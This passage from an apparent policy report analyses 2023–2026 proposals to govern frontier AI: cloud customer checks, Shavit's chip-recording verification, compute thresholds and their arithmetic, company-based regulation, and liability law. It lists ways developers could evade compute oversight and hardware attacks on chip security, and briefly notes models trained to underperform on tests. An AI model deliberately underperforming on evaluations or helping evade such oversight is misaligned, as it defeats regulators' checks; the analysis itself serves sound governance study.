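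The cloud company would then compare the customer with a "high-risk" profile written by the government. Warning signs might include being on a US sanctions list, strong ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, or a request for far more compute than current leading models had needed. The company would report customers who matched and keep records on the rest. Unlike a register, the scheme might therefore leave the government with no record of an established American developer that rented a typical amount of compute. Egan and Heim wanted the scheme mainly to close a gap in export controls, and proposed that cloud companies should need a licence to sell above-threshold compute to foreign organisations on a US blacklist. They thought it could also support safety rules later, for instance by having the cloud company confirm a developer's safety practices before granting access.

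The history of bank reporting gave reasons for caution. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, and customers began splitting deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. By 2022, US financial institutions were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year on compliance with financial crime rules. Egan and Heim expected a much smaller burden for AI because only a few companies sell compute on a large scale, and they sell it to a small number of customers.

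### Chips that keep a record

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used, but it often cannot tell what the chips were doing. In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that chips store evidence of their use. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) The Future of Life Institute cited his design when it asked for chips that alert regulators.

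His scheme relies on each chip holding and updating a piece of the model during training, because large models have too many parameters to fit in one chip's memory. At random moments the firmware would copy that piece and calculate a hash, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it. The chip would store the hash, and its owner would keep the copy. Because the moments are random, someone trying to cheat could not swap in an innocent piece just before the firmware made its copy.

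The developer would also keep a transcript of the training, with the data in the order it was used, the settings and saved versions of the model. An inspector would choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. The developer would then have to show that the training described in its transcript produced the pieces the chips had recorded.

Inspectors would repeat only some stretches of a training run between saved versions of the model and check whether the results roughly matched, because repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original. They would do this on a small group of chips that both sides trusted, with no outside connection, to keep the developer's data secret. Inspectors would learn which chips existed from a directory tracing every chip from the factory to its current owner.

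Shavit said this design had unsolved problems. The most serious was checking the training transcript, because researchers had already found ways to fool earlier methods. A government willing to spend more than the original cost of training would have an even better chance of producing a convincing fake.

### Sixteen thousand chips for three months

Suppose an American start-up rents 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from an American cloud company for 90 days. Each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the maximum total is:

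16,000 × 10^15 × 86,400 seconds × 90 days ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

Suppose also that the start-up plans to use all of it to train one model, and that the government has set Egan and Heim's threshold at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a rough estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4.

| Scheme | What somebody would report | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | Size, training methods, data and known capabilities | A government registry, in confidence | Before anyone deploys or uses the model |
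| Anthropic | Planned size and compute, completion date, safety plan, responsible staff | The US government, in confidence | Before training starts |
| Future of Life Institute | A completed risk assessment; an alert from the chips if the run is unauthorised | A regulator for the alert; not stated for the assessment | Before the start-up gets the chips; during training for the alert |
| Egan and Heim | Identity, owners and purpose | The cloud company, which tells the Commerce Department if the customer looks high-risk | At the time of the order |
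| Shavit | Hashes from the chips and a training transcript | Inspectors | During training, with inspections within about a month of the end |

The start-up's order is so large that the cloud company would check it in advance. If the start-up had rented the chips without saying how long it needed them, it would have received the 50 per cent warning after about a week and crossed the threshold on the fifteenth day. The order is also six times the estimate for GPT-4, so the cloud company would probably report the start-up as high-risk even if its owners were respectable.

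Under Shavit's scheme, suppose the cloud company owns 100,000 chips and 16 per cent of them were used to train the model. If each chip records its memory once every ten days on average, almost all the chips used would hold evidence of the run. Inspecting 14 chips at random would give about a 91 per cent chance of finding it, because the chance of picking none of those chips is 0.84^14, or about 9 per cent. Small runs are much harder to find. Shavit calculated that catching one the size of GPT-3 at the same company would take about 24,300 inspections a year. For runs of around 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, he estimated that about 232 inspectors would be needed, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

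The example assumes that all the rented compute goes into one run. Egan and Heim noted that, in practice, experiments and refinements can bring a developer's total compute to two to four times that of the training run. The start-up's final run might then take only 3 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP. It would be below Anthropic's threshold and need no registration, although the cloud company would still have counted 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

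### Ways round the schemes

An American KYC rule would bind American companies, which owned most of the world's large data centres in 2023. Customers who valued secrecy could move to non-American providers, and Europe hosted about a quarter of all data centres. Egan and Heim wanted allies to adopt matching rules, with an international body like the one that sets anti-money-laundering standards. They thought the United States could ultimately withhold chips from those that refused. That threat would have little effect on a Chinese developer using chips it already owned.

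Know-your-customer (KYC) rules also miss companies that train in their own data centres, such as Google and Meta, because there is no customer to check. Egan and Heim suggested defining "compute provider" broadly enough that these companies would have to keep records on themselves, which they thought would probably need a new executive order. Pre-registration seems to suit these companies better, since large, well-known companies are unlikely to hide a training run from their own government.

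A customer could divide its work among several cloud companies so that none of them saw a total above the threshold. Egan and Heim thought developers would be reluctant to do this because training works best on one tightly connected group of chips. They also wanted cloud companies to compare customer lists, perhaps with a cryptographic method that reveals only the names the lists have in common, though antitrust law might restrict such exchanges.

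Training across several sites has become easier since. Google trained Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, across multiple data centres, but it owned all of them and could count the total compute. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect released a model trained on machines on three continents. That run took roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/300 of the estimate for GPT-4, so it is weak evidence that a customer could hide a frontier run by spreading it across sites.

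Privacy limits what governments could learn under any of these schemes. Some cloud companies sell services that hide a customer's data even from the company, and a customer can lie about its purpose. How a customer connects its chips gives some indication of whether it is training a model or running a finished one. Shavit's scheme could reveal much more, but his firmware could not easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. He would have exempted some chips from recording until somebody solved that problem. Meanwhile, inspectors could check only the chips that an owner let them monitor.

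A register of training runs would attract spies even though it held no models. Hadfield and colleagues wanted strong protection against hacking, and Anthropic asked for legal safeguards against disclosure and theft. Anthropic also warned that leaked details of training runs could speed up a race between companies or hostile states. Its own list of fields for the register included the names of responsible staff, which would help anyone trying to recruit or blackmail them. Governments have failed to protect such records before. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken the background-check records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Limiting the register to the size, date and owner of each run would greatly reduce the damage from a leak, but would also make it less useful to officials.

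Chips already sold were the hardest problem for Shavit. By early 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands, many without the security features his scheme required, and governments could not locate all of them. He expected these older chips to matter less as faster ones replaced them, but said that until then they limited how small a training run inspectors could reliably detect. Starting early was useful because every chip sold without recording hardware would add to the unmonitored stock.

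### Verification work in 2025 and 2026

The recording hardware was still not ready three years later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey of possible methods, found that the most practical ones involved monitoring or administration. The methods it considered most necessary for checking compliance with a treaty all needed more research. These were counting operations on the chip, proving what a training run had done and switching chips off remotely. The stock of unmonitored chips has therefore kept growing, as Shavit feared.

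Existing security features have also proved weaker than Shavit's scheme would require. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing under $1,000. With those keys they could make an Nvidia chip appear to be running in its protected mode when it was not. Shavit expected attacks by people with physical access and relied on inspectors to find the damage, but this equipment sits between the processor and its memory, so it may leave no damage on the chip.

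*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) describes a way to record a fingerprint of the data passing through a cluster's network, using equipment outside the chips. This should work with chips already sold, since it needs no new hardware inside them. The fingerprints would be raw evidence of how the owner used the chips, but inspectors would still need a way to tell from them whether a run had broken any rules.

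Checks that rely on people are closer to use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (September 2026) rates video tours of data centres as relatively established. In these tours, an auditor directs the camera to confirm that exported chips are where the buyer said they would be. The paper also proposes auditing how much compute cloud companies supply to each customer, which it classes as novel, meaning that export officials do not yet use such audits. They would address a weakness Egan and Heim had acknowledged, that a regulator might not notice a cloud company neglecting its checks.

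All these methods work best on chips whose owners have declared them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a developer that does forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then uses the results in a large training run on monitored chips. Inspectors would know about the large run and how much compute it used, but to detect the violation they would have to examine the training methods and data. The techniques for proving which data went into a model are not yet ready for use.

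## What should trigger the rules?

Registers, licences and customer checks all need a test for which models they cover. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too loose to serve as that test. They also wanted developers to know before training whether the rules would apply. Most proposers therefore turned to training compute, which a developer can calculate in advance from two numbers.

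### Counting the arithmetic

The rule of thumb for a language model is:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in the training text, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 2 trillion tokens, which gives:

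6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Epoch AI now estimates that GPT-4's training used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 25 times as much. In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 FLOP as an example, which is almost five times the GPT-4 estimate. They calculated in a footnote that a run of that size would cost about $100 million or more in compute alone.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so Epoch worked from the number of chips and the length of the run. This method can give a different answer from the formula. Meta reported that Llama 2 70B took about 1.7 million chip-hours. At full speed those chips could have performed 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the formula's result, because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. Llama 2 was therefore just under Miotti's ceiling of 10^24 by the formula and nearly double it by chip-hours.

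Heim and Koessler (2024) pointed out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that there is no standard method for measuring training compute. Both worked at GovAI, and Heim had co-written the know-your-customer scheme for cloud companies. They recommended calculating compute from the model's design and the amount of data, and thought the details unimportant because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold each year. That is reasonable if crossing the threshold means filing a report, but under a prohibition, a twofold difference in the estimate could decide whether a company had broken the law.

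Advocates favor compute largely for practical reasons. Training runs are so expensive that companies plan them carefully, so a developer will know before starting whether it will cross a threshold. A cloud company can confirm afterwards from its billing records how much compute was used. Developers can train a model to do badly on a test, but cutting compute to stay under a threshold generally makes the model worse. The expense also keeps most people out of scope. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments, so a university laboratory would rarely use that much compute.

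Compute is only loosely connected with danger, because it is an imperfect guide to how well a model predicts text, which is an imperfect guide to the model's abilities, which are an imperfect guide to its risk. Heim and Koessler called compute a very crude proxy for risk. Compute works particularly badly for specialised biological models, which need about a hundredth as much of it as general-purpose ones. A threshold low enough to cover them would also cover a great many laboratories.

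### A filter, a licence trigger or a ceiling

The same compute threshold can have very different legal consequences. If officials use it as a filter to decide which models to examine, developers report and test the models above it, and the results determine what happens next. If it triggers a licence requirement, developers need official approval before going ahead. If it is a ceiling, no one may exceed it.

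If a compute threshold covers a harmless model by mistake and serves only as a filter, the developer loses some time on tests and paperwork. If the threshold triggers a licence, the developer may wait months, and if it is a ceiling, nobody can build the model at all. Heim and Koessler concluded that a crude measure should trigger only light, reversible duties, and that stricter duties should start at higher thresholds. Taken together, the 2023 proposals did the opposite, since Miotti's ban would have started at a hundredth of the compute at which Anderljung and colleagues thought safety rules might begin.

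Miotti's plan had two thresholds. Only a Multinational AGI Consortium could develop models above the "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, which he described as around the size of ChatGPT. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) A company working between that and a lower "danger threshold" would have to persuade a regulator certified by the consortium that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Companies below both thresholds could carry on as before. Miotti gave no figure for the danger threshold, so the number of developers who would have needed approval is unknown.

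Miotti gave several reasons for choosing 10^24 FLOP. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec had projected that computers would match the processing power of the human brain in the 2020s. GPT-4 had scored at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, some prominent researchers expected human-level AI within a few years, and the vast majority of AI work used far less than 10^24 FLOP. These reasons support a low ceiling but not that specific figure. Miotti also wrote that the frontier systems of 2023 were not yet powerful enough to threaten extinction, though GPT-4 had used about 20 times the compute he wanted to allow. The ceiling was a margin of safety, and the size it needed to be depended on how fast developers would learn to do more with the same compute.

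Miotti expected the consortium to revise the figure as algorithms improved. He wanted the United States or Britain to impose a national cap first, and most major AI powers to sign a treaty within a year of the British summit. No such treaty followed, and by February 2025 Elon Musk's xAI had released Grok-3, which Epoch estimates took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, or 460 times the proposed ceiling.

Compute thresholds still have supporters. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using them to decide when governments would pause development. It argues that officials can measure compute objectively, while methods for assessing catastrophic risk remain poor. It also recommends letting regulators change the thresholds quickly.

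### When algorithms improve

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose that algorithms improve threefold a year. A capability that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would then need, three years later:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Such a model, trained in 2026, would be far below the threshold that covered an equally capable model in 2023. Slower algorithmic progress would make little difference. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. That is four doublings in three years, so the compute required would fall to about 6.3 × 10^24.

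DeepSeek's V3 offers a rough check on the threefold annual improvement. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. At a threefold annual improvement, the compute needed would fall nearly sevenfold over that period. V3 was also better than GPT-4 on most tests, so threefold may be too low.

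The same arithmetic makes Miotti's ceiling look less strange. If algorithms were 27 times more efficient by 2026, a model trained that year with just under 10^24 FLOP would match one that needed 2.7 × 10^25 in 2023, slightly more than GPT-4 used. A ceiling set at GPT-4's level of compute would by then allow models much more capable than GPT-4.

Lowering the threshold each year could keep a dangerous ability within the rules, but it would also bring in much smaller companies, because chips are getting cheaper too. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, if 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million in 2023, it would cost about $37 million in 2026, and 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.4 million. A regulator that lowered the threshold that far would end up supervising any start-up with that much to spend. If the regulator left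 the threshold alone, more companies would cross it every year, and the dangerous ability would still become available to companies below it.

Heim and Koessler thought the threshold could also rise if testing showed that models of a given size were safe, or if society got better at defending itself. They recommended that officials review it at least every couple of months, far more often than most agencies revise their rules. They also described a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. This would keep the rules focused on the leading developers, but older capabilities would no longer be covered once they became cheap to develop. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that would lower the threshold as new models did better on standard tests, much as governments adjust sums of money in law for inflation.

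Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research arm and one of 24 people listed as authors on *Frontier AI Regulation*, became a leading critic of compute thresholds. In a 2024 paper quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, she called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked what the rules use thresholds for. If crossing a threshold only starts an inquiry, officials can clear the harmless models it catches, but nobody examines a dangerous model that stays below it.

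Algorithmic progress weakens a compute ceiling over time, but a ceiling might also slow that progress, since researchers need compute to test new algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop the techniques behind two leading open models. About half of the techniques could have been developed under a cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. These estimates cannot show how researchers would have adapted to a cap, but they suggest that one at 10^24 would have left much algorithmic progress unaffected.

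### The models that crossed the line

Epoch's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models from 12 companies, including Mistral in France, Huawei in China and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch could not rule out another 22 models. Only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 appear to have passed 10^26. Within about two years of GPT-4, then, a 10^25 threshold no longer singled out a handful of firms, though a 10^26 threshold still did.

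Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. These figures exclude versions that developers make by further training an existing model, so a law that counted every version would cover more.

Outsiders cannot count a model's compute very accurately. When a company publishes too little, Epoch estimates compute from the model's test scores. When its researchers tested this method on models whose compute they knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator could demand the real number, which would avoid this problem with developers who reported honestly.

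A more serious difficulty is that a newer and better model may have used less training compute than an older one. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. In September 2025 Epoch's researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably used less on GPT-5, the more capable model it released in August. They thought OpenAI had gained more by adding compute after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy for dangerous models can fail.

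Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. At the time, later refinement typically used about 1 per cent as much compute, and they did not expect it to let a model skip generations. Months later, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1. It had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train o1 to reason at length before replying. o1 did much better than other leading models at mathematics and coding. A smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many of them at both, and Epoch thinks it probably used less than 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025 some observers estimated that refinement took 10 to 20 per cent of training compute. The European Union's rule, which adds up the compute from all stages before release, has held up better on this point than Heim and Koessler's advice.

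Even a complete count of training would leave out the compute that a model uses when it answers. Models like o1 do better the longer they work on a question. Producing a token takes only the prediction step, about two operations per parameter, so if a model the size of Llama 2 70B wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, it would use:

2 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^4 = 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP

That is about one 600-millionth of the training run. A developer could use a hundred times as much on a difficult problem without changing the training figure in the regulator's files.

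*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing rules that use compute thresholds and finds that none imposes any duty on compute used this way. It also reports four ways a developer could reach frontier ability while staying under a training threshold: refining a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute on answers. The last is expensive for a service with millions of customers, but the expense would be much less of an obstacle for someone who needed one very good answer.

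### Tests, parameters, money and effective compute

Heim and Koessler compared training compute with the other measures that a regulator might use. They described their ratings as a first pass.

| Measure | Link with risk | Ease of measuring | Difficulty of evading | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
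| Tests of ability | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |

Tests measure something closer to what regulators care about, but the article from the Institute for Law & AI recommends compute as the first filter, largely because of problems with testing. A developer can run tests only once there is a model to test, which is too late for any rule about training. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a score, and different testers choose different tests. A compute threshold avoids these problems at the first stage, and the few models above it are then tested. The article adds that the European Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold if it finds the model equally capable, which partly addresses the o1-mini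 problem.

Reasoning models have also made test scores harder to use as a trigger. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that a single score under one set of conditions cannot fully describe a frontier model, because its success rate may keep rising as testers let it use more tokens. A law that set a threshold score would also have to specify how many tokens the model could use, and a developer who allowed more might get a stronger result.

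The number of parameters in a model is easy to count but misleading. DeepSeek's V3 has almost ten times as many parameters as Llama 2 70B but uses about half as many to process each token. Developers can also remove parameters from a finished model without making it much weaker.

Effective compute is meant to adjust for better algorithms. It expresses a model's performance as the compute needed to reach it with the methods of an earlier date. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 counts as 2.7 × 10^26 in 2023 terms, so a threshold stated in those terms would keep marking the same level of performance. However, someone has to choose the test that defines equal performance, and disclosing a model's effective compute would reveal how far a company's private methods have advanced. Heim and Koessler considered the measure promising for companies'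 internal use but advised regulators not to adopt it yet.

A training-cost threshold is a useful addition to a compute threshold but a poor replacement for it. California legislators added a condition to a 2024 bill that training must also cost more than $100 million, which would have spared small developers as chips got cheaper. But a fixed sum buys a more capable model each year. On the assumptions used above, $100 million would buy more than 70 times as much effective compute in 2026 as in 2023. A cost threshold therefore keeps the number of regulated companies small but does not hold the level of danger constant. CAIP responded to this problem by using several triggers in one bill.

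### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment in July 2025, argued instead that rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers as companies, whatever models they train. Dean Ball joined the White House science office before the paper came out, but the paper does not represent the government's position. Its sample law would cover anyone who had spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten American firms were working at the frontier.

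They expected the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the technology. They also gave examples of how hard training compute had become to define. Developers now train models partly on text written by other models, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the compute used to write that text, and how to treat a run that fails and restarts from a saved version. If one model discovers a better design for the next, the second might need so little compute that the rules covering the first would not apply to it.

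Some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect an algorithm that would let a foreign government build its own frontier system, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety controls. The company might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. Banking law deals with a similar problem by regulating the bank as well as its products, because bad management can quickly make a sound product dangerous. Drugs, by contrast, do not usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

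They also objected to using dangerous abilities as the trigger, because a company that knew it would be regulated for finding such an ability would have a reason not to look. This is a good argument against starting with tests, but it is weaker if companies above some other threshold must run the tests anyway.

The start-up that rents 16,000 chips for 90 days shows the weakness of the spending rule. At the $1.80 per chip-hour that Heim and Koessler assumed, its bill would be about $62 million. It could train a model with up to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, yet its spending would be far below $1 billion unless its other costs were enormous. Officials could lower the sum, but then they would be supervising small companies again. They would also need accountants to separate general-purpose AI research from the other work of a company like Google.

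Ball and Ramakrishnan mentioned a compromise in which a model's characteristics would bring a company under the rules, which would then cover all its risky work. o1 weakened the case for compute thresholds, and this compromise would restore much of it. o1-mini was probably below 10^25 FLOP, but OpenAI had already passed that threshold with GPT-4, so a regulator supervising the company would have had the right to ask about its small models too. The compromise would not help with a developer that has never trained a very large model. Of the compute thresholds proposed in 2023 and described so far, only Miotti's was low enough to cover DeepSeek's V3.

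## Who would have paid when a model caused harm?

A developer that stays below every compute threshold can still be sued if its model harms someone. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, even if no official has judged its models dangerous beforehand. In 2023, however, American courts had hardly begun to decide how ordinary accident law applied to general-purpose models, and several advocates wanted legislators to settle the question.

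### Negligence, strict liability and shared bills

Under negligence, an injured person must show that the defendant owed her a duty to be careful, was careless, and caused her loss as a result. A lorry driver who hit a cyclist while texting has to pay, but one whose well-maintained brakes failed without warning usually does not. The harm must also be a foreseeable result of the carelessness. If a third person's deliberate crime did the damage, the defendant is often not liable unless he should have expected the crime.

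Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it even if they were careful. American courts apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, so a demolition firm pays for a neighbour's cracked wall however carefully it set the charges. They also apply a version of it to defective products, though the victim still has to prove the defect. A demolition firm that pays for every accident has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents, and to blast less often.

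Joint and several liability lets a victim collect all her damages from any one of the defendants responsible. Suppose a drunk driver and a garage that botched his brakes together cause $1 million of injuries, and a jury finds the garage 20 per cent at fault. If the driver has no money, the victim can collect the full $1 million from the garage. If each defendant owed only its own share, she would get $200,000. Many American states have limited joint and several liability since the 1980s, so the result can depend on where the accident happens.

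### What the proposers wanted to change

The Future of Life Institute argued that AI makes it unusually hard to determine who is at fault for an accident. Systems can behave in ways their developers do not understand, adapt after sale and be used in settings nobody planned for. Plug-ins already let ChatGPT order food and book travel through other companies' services. The institute therefore wanted developers to be strictly liable for harm to "individuals, property, communities, and society" from general-purpose systems and from systems likely to perform critical functions, meaning functions that could materially affect people's rights or wellbeing.

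A developer that explicitly or implicitly authorised another company to deploy its system could be jointly and severally liable with that company. A hospital that bought a diagnostic chatbot, for example, might share liability with the chatbot's maker. The institute did not say whether a developer would pay for harm done with a leaked copy. It also did not explain who could sue for harm to "society", though courts normally require a particular person who has suffered a loss.

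Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had asked in general terms for victims to be able to sue AI companies. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) proposed more specific rules in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (October 2023). Most states weigh several factors to decide whether a company owes the public a duty of care, and the results are hard to predict. CAIP wanted a statute saying that anyone working on advanced general-purpose AI always owes that duty.

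CAIP also wanted joint and several liability for tangible harm caused by advanced AI, because otherwise a developer might escape any financial penalty when a malicious user couldn't pay for the damage. If tangible damages, such as deaths, injuries or wrecked property, exceeded $100 million, the developer would be strictly liable. CAIP's main reason for strict liability was that courts judge carelessness against accepted good practice, and any practice specific enough to be useful might be out of date within a few years.

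CAIP added that after $100 million of damage it is "fair to assume that the developer was careless". But a model with hundreds of millions of users might contribute to that much loss through many small accidents, and CAIP did not say whether to add them together. The argument about changing practice is stronger, because without strict liability a court might excuse a developer for following the habits of a reckless industry.

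The rule that Bengio and colleagues wanted, limited to harms that developers could foresee and prevent, was much closer to ordinary negligence.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a man who has $50,000 uses an AI coding assistant to write software that wrecks the pumps of several water companies, causing $500 million of damage. The assistant's developer is rich enough to pay. If a jury found the developer careless, it would assign 20 per cent of the fault to the developer and 80 per cent to the man.

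| Rule | What the water companies must prove against the developer | What the developer owes if they succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, each defendant paying his own share | A duty, carelessness, causation, and that the misuse was foreseeable | $100 million |
| Negligence, joint and several liability | The same | $500 million |
| Future of Life Institute | That the model caused the damage | $500 million |
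| Center for AI Policy | That the model caused more than $100 million of tangible damage | $500 million |

If the water companies lose against the developer, they can recover only the man's $50,000, or one cent for every $100 of damage.

The institute's and CAIP's proposals lead to the same result here, but they would differ over a smaller attack. If the damage were $80 million, the institute's rule would still make the developer pay without proof of fault. Under CAIP's rule, the water companies would have to prove carelessness, but not that the developer owed them a duty, because the statute would establish that. If they proved carelessness, they could collect all $80 million from the developer even though it was only 20 per cent to blame.

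Both rules left the developer one good argument, that the man rather than the model caused the damage. CAIP plainly meant the developer to pay in such cases, but neither proposal contained wording that would stop a court from accepting that argument.

### When the damage is more than a company can pay

None of these rules can make a company pay money it does not have. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $10 billion loss, and its developer could pay at most $2 billion before going bankrupt:

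expected cost to the public = 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

expected bill for the developer = 0.001 × $2 billion = $2 million

A safeguard that removed the risk for $5 million would be well worth buying for the public, but it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $2 million, so the developer would lose $3 million by buying it. A start-up with $20 million would have an expected liability of only $20,000. After human extinction, nobody could sue. Liability therefore works worst for the disasters that most worried its advocates.

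Compulsory insurance is one answer. If the developer had to carry $10 billion of cover, a fair premium would be at least $10 million, and an insurer might charge less to a company that bought the safeguard. American nuclear law works partly this way. Reactor operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident at any plant, pay into a common fund. Together these provide about $16 billion, and Congress decides who pays for any damage beyond that. Insurers have decades of records on reactors but none on AI catastrophes, so they would have to guess at a price or refuse cover. Refusal would amount to a ban, which would give insurers much the same power as a licensing office.

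Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an unusually dangerous activity, which would bring strict liability without a new statute. He also wanted courts to award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a smaller accident showed that a developer had risked a much larger one whose damages it could not have paid.

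In the example above, the developer escapes $8 billion of the possible loss, which has an expected cost of $8 million. Suppose the same flaw also has a 10 per cent chance of first causing a $1 million accident. The punitive award would then need to be:

$8 million ÷ 0.10 = $80 million

Facing that award, the developer would bear the full $10 million expected cost of the disaster and would buy the safeguard. The calculation needs two probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards more than nine times the compensation would be lawful. This award would be 80 times the compensation, though the Court has sometimes taken into account the harm that might have happened. Weil's method would do nothing about a disaster that came without a smaller accident first.

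### Proof, open weights and surprises

The water companies might never prove which model the man used. A developer that runs a model on its own computers may have records of his requests, but the developer of an open-weight model has none. He might also have used several models and a textbook. Drawing on Guha and colleagues' comparison between chatbots and Wikipedia, a developer might argue that he could have done the same damage without its model. Harm from an engineered pandemic would be even harder to trace to a model, because investigators often struggle to establish where an outbreak began.

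Strict liability would probably deter the release of open-weight models more than any other activity. A company that publishes a model's parameters cannot monitor how people use the copies, repair them or cut off a dangerous user, yet it could be liable indefinitely for harm from any copy. Most of the benefit would go to researchers and businesses that use the model free. CAIP's threshold of $100 million would have protected publishers of fairly harmless models from the strict rule, but the institute's rule had no minimum. Advocates wanted to deter the release of the most dangerous models.

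Foreseeability is a harder problem, because the "unexpected capabilities problem" that Anderljung and colleagues described involves harms that developers do not foresee. If developers pay only for harm they could foresee, victims bear the cost of the rest, and developers may avoid looking closely for dangers. Making developers pay for all harm would include some that no reasonable test would have predicted, but it would still encourage them to test more and release models more slowly.

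### Section 230

In 2023 it was also unclear whether some of these lawsuits could proceed. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops American courts from treating a website as the publisher of what someone else wrote, so a website cannot lose a libel case over a reader's comment the way a newspaper can over a reader's letter.

An AI company could argue that Section 230 protects it because a chatbot's answer comes from the user's question and from text that other people wrote. The opposing argument is that the model composes the answer, so the company is at least partly responsible for creating it and isn't protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, took this second view in 2023.

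In June 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal tried to end the argument by introducing the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would have removed companies' Section 230 protection against civil claims and criminal charges involving their use or provision of generative AI. The wording was so broad that a website using AI to summarise a user's comment might have lost its protection for the comment itself. In December Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a recorded vote, but Senator Ted Cruz objected.

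The bill would only have removed a defence. The water companies would still have had to prove carelessness or a defect, so it was a much smaller change than the advocates wanted. Courts have since begun to allow claims of this kind. According to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, a federal court in Florida let product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead in 2025. The company had mainly argued free speech, so the ruling did not settle the dispute over Section 230.

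### The AI LEAD Act

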